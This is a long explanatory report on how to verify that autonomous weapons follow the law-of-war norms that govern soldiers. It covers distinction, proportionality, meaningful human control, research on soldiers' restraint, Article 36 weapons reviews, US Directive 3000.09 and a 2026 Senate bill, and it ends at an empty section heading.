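# Verifying that autonomous weapons follow the norms that govern human soldiers

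## What would it mean for a weapon to follow a soldier's norms?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Landmines, which are older than artificial intelligence, fit this definition because the person who buries one does not choose who steps on it. Newer systems fly and sort what their cameras record, and armies are considering using them where soldiers have so far had to decide whether to shoot. Soldiers make that decision under norms, which are standards of what a person may or must do. Some norms are legal, some are moral or professional, and others are orders. The most important orders are the rules of engagement, a military's own instructions on when and how its members may use force, which are often stricter than the law. If a weapon selects the targets instead, somebody has to work out what it would mean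 for the weapon to follow the same norms, and there is more than one possible meaning.

In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the law of war, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radar returns, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the outline and speed of one type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user therefore knows what kind of target the weapon is meant to hit, but not which specific one it will hit, or exactly when or where.

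Close-in weapon systems, which shoot down missiles heading for a ship, can work this way. So can some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until something matches the profile and then dive into it. Apart from mines, militaries mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and an operator who can call off the attack is almost always watching. The ICRC also reports that militaries are relaxing these limits, with more interest in offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets.

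A remotely piloted drone may look much the same in the air, but its pilot watches a video feed, picks one vehicle and decides when to release the missile. The drone may navigate by itself, and the missile may lock on to the vehicle the pilot marked, but neither function makes the weapon autonomous in the relevant sense, because a person still chose the specific target. Software that only recommends targets also leaves the choice to a person, at least formally. The ICRC treats these "decision-support systems" as a separate problem, partly because people rely too much on their output.

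States have argued at length over which weapons count as autonomous. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because they feared a looser description would include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom answered that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The wording determines which weapons any future agreement would cover.

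### The rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how people fight wars. Four of its protections matter most when someone picks a target.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may target only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a hotel becomes one only while, for example, troops are sleeping in it and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

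Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. For example, destroying a supply truck may be lawful on an empty road but not beside a crowded market.

Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify targets and spare civilians, including stopping an attack that proves unlawful. A gunner who learns seconds before firing that a supposed command post is a clinic full of patients must hold fire.

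People who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, are protected from attack. A soldier stops being a lawful target as soon as they drop their rifle and raise both hands.

These rules differ greatly in how much judgment they require. The bans on attacking someone who has surrendered and on using particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind, are fixed, and nobody may weigh them against military advantage. A commander can also set fixed limits on a mission's area, duration or number of strikes, or restrict its targets to objects such as warships and tanks, whose legal status rarely changes. Proportionality, by contrast, requires weighing civilian deaths against military gain, and the law provides no formula for the comparison. The gain from destroying the same radar also changes over the course of a campaign.

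Much of the difficulty comes from fixed rules that depend on facts that take judgement to establish. For example, states have never agreed on a single gesture for surrender. The ICRC notes that Canada and the United States take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France take it as surrender. A soldier laying down a weapon may also produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder it. When a civilian steals weapons from a military base, the legal status of the act depends on motive, even if the movements are identical. A civilian who steals for profit remains protected, but one who steals to help the enemy is taking part in hostilities and may be attacked while doing so.

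The ICRC concludes from cases like these that nobody can reduce the assessments to numerical values in a target profile. It is not a neutral party, since it is campaigning for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, and how well software can interpret a battlefield is an empirical question whose answer may change. But two scenes can look alike and still differ in law, and better cameras will not remove that difficulty.

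### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats responded to this worry by demanding meaningful human control, which requires people to keep enough understanding of, and power over, an attack to be responsible for it. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of the advocacy group Article 36, traces the demand to two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, with no clear understanding of the situation, is not exercising substantive control.

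The premise about the button is the more demanding of the two because it makes control depend on what the human knows as well as on having a human in the process. Roff and Moyes accordingly named conditions that strengthen control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and its surroundings; the chance to act and intervene in time; and accountability afterwards. They deliberately left "meaningful" open to signal that states still had to agree on what it meant.

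Ten years on, states still disagree about meaningful human control. Some maintain that IHL already requires it, others that the human involvement IHL requires depends on the circumstances. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states in 2025 supported a compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) explain in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* that people often take "control" to mean direct operation of the weapon, whereas "judgement" covers all the decisions behind an attack, beginning with the design of the system. Article 36 itself told delegates that "meaningful human control" and the compromise phrase were each an "overarching shorthand" that needed more specific obligations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The older phrase is still in use, and appears in the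 title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued on 18 November.

### An invented example: the munition over the village road

Arguments about "context" need a specific case to make progress. Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote a catalogue of fictional operations, set in a war between the states of Alpha and Beta, so that lawyers, officers and engineers could examine the same facts. The following case is also invented, and much smaller.

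A commander launches a loitering munition and sets it to attack military trucks for one hour, inside an area of ten square kilometres. A village road crosses the area. The target profile describes the shape and heat of one make of truck that the enemy army drives. After launch, nobody has to approve a strike. During the hour the munition's sensors pick up three vehicles that fit the profile:

- an army truck that has pulled over, its crew standing next to it with their hands up;
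- a civilian lorry of the same make, on its way to the village;
- an army truck carrying wounded soldiers to the rear, with no red cross on its roof.

The crew with their hands up are hors de combat, and nobody may attack them. Their truck is still military equipment, so a soldier could wait for the crew to walk clear and then destroy it. The lorry is a civilian object, but if the enemy had borrowed it that morning, a profile built on the morning's intelligence would be out of date by noon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a civilian bus carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers before the strike arrives. The only visible sign that the wounded are protected may be a few stretchers under a canvas cover, and from above there may be no sign at all.

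The munition counts as autonomous even though a person chose "military trucks" as the target. Robert in den Bosch, chair of the UN expert group on these weapons, addressed this point on 4 September 2026, just before the group adopted its text in Geneva. According to the UN transcript, he distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers chose themselves and a category of targets within which the system determines what to engage. The group's description still covers a weapon that selects its targets from a category.

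Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC dates it from activation, because that is the last moment at which a human can make the assessment. The commander's hardest task therefore comes before the munition has found anything. It is to judge every strike that could follow, anywhere in the ten square kilometres and at any time in the hour, allowing for changes that a reasonable person would foresee. The ICRC adds that activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier is an indiscriminate attack when civilian vehicles in the area could foreseeably set it off. On the ICRC's reading, if lorries of this make often use the village road, the invented commander has broken the law at launch, whatever the munition later hits.

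### Three claims that sound like one

If the manufacturer announces that the munition "follows the rules a soldier would follow", the claim could be about the munition's behaviour, the cause of that behaviour, or the people who use the munition.

As a claim about behaviour, following a soldier's norms means that the munition does what those norms require. It spares the surrendering crew, the lorry and the wounded, and strikes the trucks that a soldier could lawfully strike. Observers can check this by comparing the strikes with the facts on the ground, at least in the situations they see.

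The stronger, causal claim is that the munition behaves as it does because of the norms, or because of the facts that the norms make relevant. Suppose it spared a surrendering crew because its software passes over any vehicle with a cold engine, and the crew had switched theirs off an hour earlier. The behaviour was right, but the surrender did not cause it, and the munition would kill a crew that surrendered with the engine running. For the norm to govern the munition, the crew's raised hands have to change the outcome whether or not the engine is running (philosophers discuss a broader version of this demand as the "tracking condition"). The munition does not have to understand surrender as a person does.

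The claim about people is that the commander, the operators, the state and the machine together comply with the law. This can be true even if the munition has very poor perception. If soldiers have closed the road and checked that no civilian vehicle remains in the area, the munition does not need to tell a lorry from an army truck. Many of today's systems are used lawfully on much the same basis, behind barriers or far from civilians. But if a commander launches over a busy road without asking what drives there, the attack is unlawful in the ICRC's view, even if by luck every strike lands on a proper target. An unforeseeable fault may also send a munition into a house after a careful launch over a closed road. The munition's behaviour is then wrong, although the commander may have done everything the law requires.

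Strictly speaking, only the claim about people concerns legal compliance. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the same UN expert group, states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The ICRC likewise holds that commanders and combatants must determine whether their attacks are lawful and cannot delegate that determination to a machine process. A munition has no duties and so cannot breach any. "The machine follows the law" is shorthand either for behaviour that would be lawful if a soldier had chosen it or for lawful use by the people in charge. If the civilian lorry burns, investigators will have to look at the people who wrote the profile, approved the weapon for service or launched it over an open road.

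## What governs a human soldier, and how do armies check it?

If a soldier rather than a munition had burned the civilian lorry, investigators would still look at the people who gave the orders, but they would also ask the soldier what he or she had seen, what the morning briefing had covered, and why firing had seemed right. Armies restrain their members in many ways at once because no single restraint is dependable. A weapon that is supposed to follow the same norms needs a counterpart or substitute for each restraint.

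### Rules, orders and drill

Most soldiers learn the law indirectly, through rules of engagement, briefings and orders. These have the clearest counterpart in a machine, because engineers can program a boundary, a time limit or a list of permitted targets, and the software will apply it the same way on every flight. The counterpart is weaker when a rule calls for judgement. A soldier who is told that civilian harm must not be "excessive" already has ideas about what a life is worth, whereas software has only what its developers put into it.

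Rules of engagement also change quickly. A platoon commander can order soldiers one morning not to fire on taxis without permission, and they will probably assume the order covers minibuses too. An autonomous weapon whose software has no category for taxis needs new software before it can follow that order.

But knowing the rules does little to make people follow them. In *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, a study for the ICRC, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) reanalysed a survey of some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. They also questioned about a hundred combatants and former combatants in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. Everywhere, people agreed that war has limits and that fighters must spare civilians. They agreed less when the questions described a dilemma, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. The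 ICRC's own teaching made people readier to acknowledge the rules but had no direct effect on their readiness to apply them. The study measured readiness to apply the rules by what combatants told interviewers they would do, so the gap between belief and conduct in battle may be wider still.

Orders had more influence. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that most people obey an authority they regard as legitimate, even against their own convictions. They also concluded that violations seem to result more often from tacit permission, or from the lack of a clear order to respect the law, than from an order to break it. Soldiers, in other words, draw conclusions from a commander's silence. A munition does not, but where its instructions have a gap, its behaviour depends on whatever its developers happened to build or train into it.

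Of the things that govern a soldier, drill is the most like programming. Recruits repeat movements until they can load, aim and fire without thinking, even when exhausted. A machine has that consistency from the start. But armies also want soldiers to break off a drilled movement when the person in their sights raises both hands, which requires them to keep noticing things the drill left out.

### Comrades, honour and the court martial

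The 2004 study recommended training combatants, giving them strict orders, punishing disobedience, and teaching the law rather than the moral values behind it, because a combatant is not morally autonomous. The ICRC's 2018 sequel, *The Roots of Restraint in War* by Terry and McQuinn, partly reversed this advice. It drew on surveys of and interviews with 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers, and found that values and comrades mattered at least as much as the threat of punishment.

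In one experiment, Australian soldiers advised their commander whether to strike an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where the attack would probably kill civilians. One group learned nothing more. Others read that the unit's legal officer considered the strike unlawful, that most of the unit thought it unethical, or both. Officers responded more than other ranks to the lawyer's view and to their comrades' view, and they responded most when they read both. A related experiment in both armies varied the share of comrades who took a view from a quarter to three quarters, and the effect tailed off above one half. The strikes were hypothetical, but the results suggest that a unit can restrain its members before everyone is convinced.

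Supervision works partly by example. Junior soldiers followed the example above all of junior non-commissioned officers, the corporals and sergeants who live and fight beside them. A person can supervise a machine by watching it and stopping it, but not by setting it an example. Fifty copies of one munition also have no unit culture. They share any faults in their software, and none of them will object to what the others do.

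The downside of unit culture is that comrades cover for one another. Australian authorities held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in their forces between 1971 and 2009, and new cases kept appearing. Loyalty to comrades doesn't affect a munition, and engineers can make it record everything its sensors pick up.

Honour is harder to classify. One Australian soldier told the researchers that after a fight "you need to be able to look at yourself in a mirror". Terry and McQuinn separate people who follow a norm because they calculate rewards and punishments, people who follow it to fit in with the group, and people who have made it part of who they are. They consider the last kind of compliance the most durable, particularly in small units far from any senior officer. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a project by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues with funding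 from the US military research agency DARPA, proposes adding a letter to a weapon's test score for "honor enhancement", because an attacker can choose a more honourable way to engage or abandon the attack. A weapon could earn that letter by copying honourable conduct, without the self-respect that motivates a soldier.

The prospect of a court martial also influenced the Australian and Philippine soldiers. They worried much more about punishment under their own military and domestic law than under IHL as such, though comrades and "army values" influenced them more than either. Developers of learning systems penalise wrong outputs during training, which changes how the system behaves later. This resembles drill more than a threat, because the prospect of punishment does not deter a weapon in service.

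### Anger, fear and the case for machines

The best-known figures on soldiers' misconduct come from Iraq. In the late summer of 2006, the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines there, and included questions about ethics for the first time. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). Soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

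Attitudes were worse than reported conduct. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reported that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and that fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person at 44%, while the Los Angeles Times' *Fight by the rules, U.S. forces are told* puts it at a little more than half. On either figure, a commander could not count on witnesses to report a killing.

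Numbers like these support the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's long-standing argument that autonomous systems could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. Soldiers shoot too early because they are afraid, and too often because they are angry or want revenge, and engineers can build robots without these emotions. A robot does not have to fire first to save its own life, so it can wait until the target is certain. It may also combine more sensor data, faster, than a person under fire can. In a mixed team, it could record abuses that soldiers keep quiet about. The argument is about what such machines may eventually do, and does not depend on weapons now in service doing it.

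The evidence partly supports this. Warner and colleagues found that intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in one US brigade, and that post-traumatic stress no longer mattered once they allowed for combat. A machine is not affected by its previous firefights. But the Iraq survey covered kicks, insults and broken property, which are not relevant to a loitering munition. It also measured how many soldiers had ever misbehaved, so it shows that soldiers are fallible but does not give the share of their decisions to shoot that were wrong, which a comparison with a weapon would need.

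The 2004 study points to a deeper difficulty with the argument. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found that the people who violate the law are mostly not sadistic or irrational. They go along with their group, defer to authority, see themselves as victims and come to regard the enemy as vermin. The ICRC delegates who took part believed that fighters more often attack civilians deliberately than because they cannot tell them from combatants. If the delegates are right, calmer behavior and better sensors address the smaller part of the problem, and a leader who wants to attack civilians could still use a machine that feels no anger.

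Critics reply that emotions restrain killing as well as provoke it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that taking people out of the decision would weaken protections for civilians that exist outside the law. It also argued that a robot could never tell a frightened civilian from an attacker, because that requires understanding intentions. That second argument was based on the software of 2012, which has changed greatly since. The argument about restraint has held up better. An autonomous weapon has no inhibition against killing at any range. People find it difficult to kill at close range, according to many studies described by Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, though distance and screens weaken the inhibition.

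The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller fairly replies that anyone who credits soldiers with compassion must also count the times they felt none and killed civilians on purpose. Nobody can currently make that comparison, because a massacre leaves bodies, while a soldier who lowers a rifle out of pity usually leaves no trace. Terry and McQuinn point out that proving restraint means proving that something could have happened and did not. The strongest argument for machines is therefore the one about self-preservation, which does not depend on whether soldiers' emotions do more good than harm.

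### The soldier who does not shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) try to avoid relying on the missing numbers by assuming, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers do. They still object to the weapons, starting from the premise that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. They use an example that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He could lawfully have shot the man but did not, partly because a man holding up his trousers no longer looked like a "Fascist".

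Compassion is only one reason a soldier might have for holding back. Shany and Shereshevsky value soldiers' ability to decline to fire for any reason, even one they cannot explain, because it means that nobody's death is settled until the last moment. An autonomous weapon would use force systematically, to the full extent that the law allows. They concede that it is not obvious how programmers' decision to direct a weapon at a lawful target differs morally from that of a soldier who pulls a trigger, perhaps on coordinates from a distant command centre. They answer that the soldier can still change their mind.

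Engineers could program leniency, for instance by ruling out attacks on anyone who is not carrying a weapon. This stricter order would be useful, but it would give the weapon no more choice than before. Building a weapon that spared people unpredictably would be little improvement, since its makers could not rule out that it would also kill unpredictably. People accept inexplicable mercy from Orwell because they understand him well enough to know what sort of impulse it was. The essay therefore identifies a real loss that better engineering cannot repair. Whether that loss outweighs saving many civilian lives is a moral question that the essay's assumption leaves open.

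Orwell was free to shoot, but a soldier ordered to kill prisoners must refuse. Customary IHL requires every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that is plainly illegal. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, anyone who carries out such an order cannot use superior orders as a defence. The article classes all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. The law presumes that combatants have enough moral autonomy to refuse such orders, and Terry and McQuinn cite the courts' rejection of "I was only following orders" against the earlier study's claim that combatants lack that autonomy.

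Soldiers do not always refuse to take part in unlawful acts. During a week-long exercise at Australia's Royal Military College, in which cadets went short of sleep and food, instructors tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, and were shocked when they later heard the recordings. No single soldier can be relied on to refuse. But killing the people of a village by hand takes many soldiers, and any of them might refuse, warn somebody or testify. The same attack with autonomous weapons might need only a few people.

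Engineers can build refusals into a weapon, such as a block on firing inside hospital grounds. A block works only against unlawful orders that somebody foresaw, and only while the people who control the software leave it in place. To have soldiers kill the surrendering truck crew, the commander above the village road would have to find one willing to shoot people with their hands up. The commander could instead use the munition with a target profile that doesn't account for raised hands.

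### How armies trust people they cannot predict

Armies check soldiers without predicting each shot they will fire. They reject some applicants, train the rest, give them responsibility in stages, watch them and punish offenders. A recruit first fires on a range with an instructor alongside, then on exercises, then on patrol under a corporal, and may command others who are firing only after years of this.

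There is now better evidence than in 2004 of how much the training contributes. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, surveyed 1,126 US Army officer trainees at the beginning or the end of their courses. Some attended the four-year academy at West Point, which devotes many hours to the law and ethics of war. Others took a part-time programme at civilian universities or a three-month course. Bell asked whether they would risk members of their own unit to limit civilian deaths. By the end of their course, West Point cadets put civilians first. The shorter courses barely changed answers to that question, although they made trainees more willing to give up a military advantage to protect civilians. Civilian students showed no such change over their time at university, so growing older does not explain the result.

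Bell's surveys of combat veterans are weaker evidence about conduct. Veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan recalled that leaders from West Point enforced IHL more often than other leaders did. They also rated West Point leaders higher on emphasis on ethics and priority for civilians, but those differences were not statistically significant. Veterans whose leaders stressed protecting civilians also reported that their units protected civilians more. However, the same veterans described both the leader and the unit, so a good opinion of one may have influenced their account of the other.

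In Iraq, commanders gave a much shorter course to a brigade of some 3,500 soldiers about halfway through a 15-month deployment. They led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes around clips from war films such as *Platoon*, and each leader taught the leaders immediately below, down to the smallest teams. Warner and colleagues compared anonymous answers from random samples of the brigade before the sessions and three to four months after.

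| Soldiers who reported that they... | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| damaged property without need | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| hit or kicked a non-combatant without need | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent one | 41.6% | 64.4% |

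The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that. The study had no comparison group without the training, and soldiers who have just heard their commander's views on misconduct may be less willing to admit to it, even anonymously. But the second group had seen somewhat more combat, which should have made its conduct worse.

If an hour of conversation did have this much effect, it was because the soldiers already understood nearly everything that mattered. They knew what a home is, what it is like to be frightened, and why a family might resent a broken door. Instructors depend on the same shared understanding when they assess people. A cadet who respects a surrender in a training village will almost certainly recognise one in the snow, from a different army, with a scarf in place of a white flag, so instructors don't need to test that case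 separately. They can't rely on this understanding with a machine, which may have passed the exercise for a reason that would never occur to a person, like the cold engine that saved the truck crew in the earlier example.

Autonomous weapons also largely lack a soldier's ability to give reasons. A sergeant can ask "Why did you fire?", compare the answer with what others saw, and correct a misunderstanding before the next patrol. Soldiers lie and misremember, and a weapon's logs may be far more exact about what its sensors registered and when. But a log of measurements doesn't explain why the weapon fired, and if the software also produces an explanation in words, someone still has to verify that it matches what caused the shot.

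Unlike a soldier, an autonomous weapon cannot be held to account. An army can withdraw or repair a faulty one, but blame has to fall on people, and lawyers disagree about whether there will always be a suitable person.

Other methods also work for autonomous weapons, and some work better. A military can reject a bad design as it rejects a bad recruit, and can test a new weapon in an empty desert before using it near a village. Engineers can run the same software through a million simulated encounters, far more than a recruit could complete in training. Extending trust in stages as a weapon builds a good record needs more care, because an update can change the weapon's behavior overnight, whereas a sergeant with ten good years is still the same person after promotion. A software flaw is also present in every copy, while an unsuitable soldier is usually an isolated case.

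### Which soldier is the yardstick?

"The same norms as a soldier" can mean the standard that armies and courts apply to soldiers, or the way soldiers actually behave. The argument that robots could outperform humans is based on behaviour, which the Iraq figures make look easy to improve on. The test scale that Arkin and colleagues have since proposed uses the standard rather than soldiers' actual record. A weapon scores 0 if its proposed use is illegal and 1 if it achieves minimal legal compliance, as defined by a military lawyer. Higher scores represent percentage improvements on that minimum.

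They are right to leave out how soldiers actually behave. A soldier on trial for shooting a prisoner cannot plead that other soldiers do it too, and a manufacturer should not be able to defend its weapon that way either. Soldiers' conduct also changes. In the brigade in Iraq, the share of soldiers who admitted to needless damage fell by nearly two thirds within months, so the same weapon might be better than soldiers in August and worse by the following spring. A manufacturer who could choose the comparison would choose an exhausted, badly led unit to make its weapon look better.

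Holding machines to the legal standard means requiring feasible precautions, not perfection. A soldier who takes such precautions and still mistakes a civilian lorry for an army truck has made a tragic error but has not necessarily broken the law. To decide whether to give a particular task to machines or to troops, a military also needs to compare how the two actually behave on that task under the same conditions. A weapon could meet the legal standard and still be the worse choice, because well-led soldiers often hold back more than the law requires.

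The same standard can also be stricter for a machine than for a person. Rules of engagement let soldiers defend themselves, so a soldier may fire at someone who seems to be reaching for a rifle, because waiting to be sure could be fatal. A munition has no life to lose, so that reason would not apply if its developers gave it the same permission. When its sensors cannot show whether the crew beside the truck are picking up their weapons or putting them down, and nobody else is in danger, the munition should hold its fire, even if that means the crew shoot it down.

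## What do weapons reviews and military tests check today?

Before an army buys the invented munition, someone should check whether it holds its fire when its sensors cannot tell a surrender from an attack. Military lawyers review new weapons, testers try them on ranges, and the companies that build them run their own trials. These groups look for different things, and a munition could pass all their checks without anyone having tested how it responds to raised hands.

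### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while a state is studying or developing a weapon, and also when it buys one that somebody else designed. The treaty prescribes no method, but the ICRC published a guide in 2006, and the states that have described their procedures go through roughly the same steps:

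1. The reviewers establish what the weapon is, what it does to people and objects, and how the force intends to use it.
2. They check whether a treaty or customary law bans it outright, as the law bans blinding lasers and chemical weapons.
3. If they find no specific ban, they apply the general ones. They ask whether the weapon causes suffering beyond what its military purpose needs, whether it is indiscriminate by nature (because nobody can aim it at a particular military objective or limit its effects), and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.
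4. They approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it on conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns.

For weapons that no existing rule covers, the ICRC would add a test based on the principles of humanity and the public conscience. States disagree about whether failing that test alone makes a weapon illegal.

The reviewers are usually lawyers in the armed forces or the defence ministry, and they depend on engineers, doctors and testers for facts. Few governments publish the results. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but published counts have seldom found more than about twenty that openly run regular reviews. Others may run them without disclosing it. The United States and Sweden have both reviewed their weapons since 1974, although the United States never joined the protocol.

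These questions work for a rifle because a lawyer can find out what the bullet does to a body, confirm that it goes where the soldier points it, and leave the choice of target to the soldier. With the munition over the village road, part of that choice is built into the weapon, so the lawyers also have to consider rules that normally concern the user, such as distinction and precautions. They need facts that are not on any data sheet, such as how often a civilian lorry fits the target profile and how that varies with weather and country. They can still approve the weapon on conditions, but only if somebody has worked out which conditions matter.

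The munition can also change after the review. An engineer can retrain the recognition software overnight, and an operator may be able to load a new target profile in the field, replacing the army truck with a pickup that is common in the area. Lawyers generally accept that a substantial modification calls for a new review, but they haven't agreed on what counts as substantial in software. Reviewing the munition again after every correction would keep known faults in service longer, but if lawyers let corrections through without a new review, their approval would soon refer to software that is no longer in use. No outside body checks whether a state did the review at all, which matters for any treaty that relies on reviews.

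### Directive 3000.09

The United States adds a policy review to the legal one. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and a commander who picks the area, hour and target profile may have exercised enough judgment, depending on the circumstances. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), points out that the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition.

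Senior officials would review the munition twice. Before formal development, they would check that the weapon is designed to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions; that the design makes failures rare and limits their consequences; that there is a realistic test plan; and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, they would check whether tests show that it works as planned, whether operators understand the controls, and whether lawyers have cleared the finished product. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it each time. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal one. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against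 incoming missiles.

The directive also requires tests under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and further tests after software changes. For the munition, this would mean testing with smoke, jamming, decoys and possibly civilian lorries of the same make. The directive is meant to minimise unintended attacks, but it sets no maximum acceptable error rate and lets testers decide which protected people and objects to include.

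The Pentagon had not replaced the directive by the summer of 2026, when the Arms Control Association still described its review as the existing process. But there is pressure to change it. In July Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. The department has also been reorganising to buy and use far more unmanned weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to create a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months after the proposal, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

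### What the Senate committee proposed

The directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of it into law through section 1647 of the annual defence bill (*Senate Bill 4784*, 2026, reproduced by Bill Sponsor). Most of the wording came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and some came from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted it. The section would also make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" while providing appropriate human oversight.

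As far as practicable, a lethal autonomous weapon would have to:

- let operators supervise it during the mission;
- let them stop its use of force at any stage;
- allow manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it;
- give operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" to understand and oversee it;
- keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, so that investigators can later review whether an attack complied with the law and the rules of engagement.

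The requirements for supervision, termination and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that builds a munition without a radio link could argue that the munition's design makes supervision inappropriate. The duty to keep records has no such qualification, but a munition that explodes on its target destroys its records unless it has already transmitted them.

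The committee also defines two levels of risk. Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no risk to human life if they failed, and Level 2 covers those that would pose a moderate or high risk. The level mainly determines how many of the testing requirements apply. The two levels don't settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means, because the text does not specify how much judgement a person has to exercise at either level.

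The munition over the village road might not count as an autonomous weapon under the bill. The bill defines the term in the usual way, but a weapon does not qualify merely because it uses terminal guidance to find and follow "a target class designated by a human operator". Military trucks are a target class, so a manufacturer's lawyer could argue that the commander designated the class and the munition only homed in on it. An opponent would reply that searching ten square kilometres for an hour is more than terminal guidance. Under the UN expert group's description, the munition clearly counts as an autonomous weapon.

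The exemptions leave another gap because they include operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden attacks by engaging objects rather than people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. A similar system could be exempt from the new reviews because its intended targets are missiles.

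The bill would require the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that the weapons it covers work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Testers would look for unexpected behaviour, check that trained operators can read the controls and switch functions off, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. They would also have to identify any new "operating state" (a mode such as searching, tracking or attacking), and the director could order separate tests of it. The weapons would also be monitored for changes in their surroundings, data or use that could make them fail.

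This handles updates better than Article 36, which doesn't mention them. However, each approval would stay valid for three years and would cover any "substantially similar variant", a term the committee did not define. If a developer retrained the munition on images from a different country, it might still qualify as a similar variant but behave quite differently in use.

The bill departs further from current practice in what it requires after deployment. Units would report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and near misses to a central incident repository, modelled on aviation safety reporting. They would have to report a weapon that selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. Suppose an operator calls the munition off as it dives towards the civilian lorry. Nobody is hurt and no case goes to court, but engineers would learn from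 the report that the profile fits lorries. Operators could also report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. The department would share its findings internally, and Congress would receive an annual report on how the section was working.

Incident reporting in aviation works largely because pilots and controllers notice their own near misses. If nobody is watching an autonomous munition when it has a near miss over a village, there may be no witness who knows what the weapon was about to do. A repository of near misses would then depend on the weapon's own records.

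### An unfinished bill and a smaller test office

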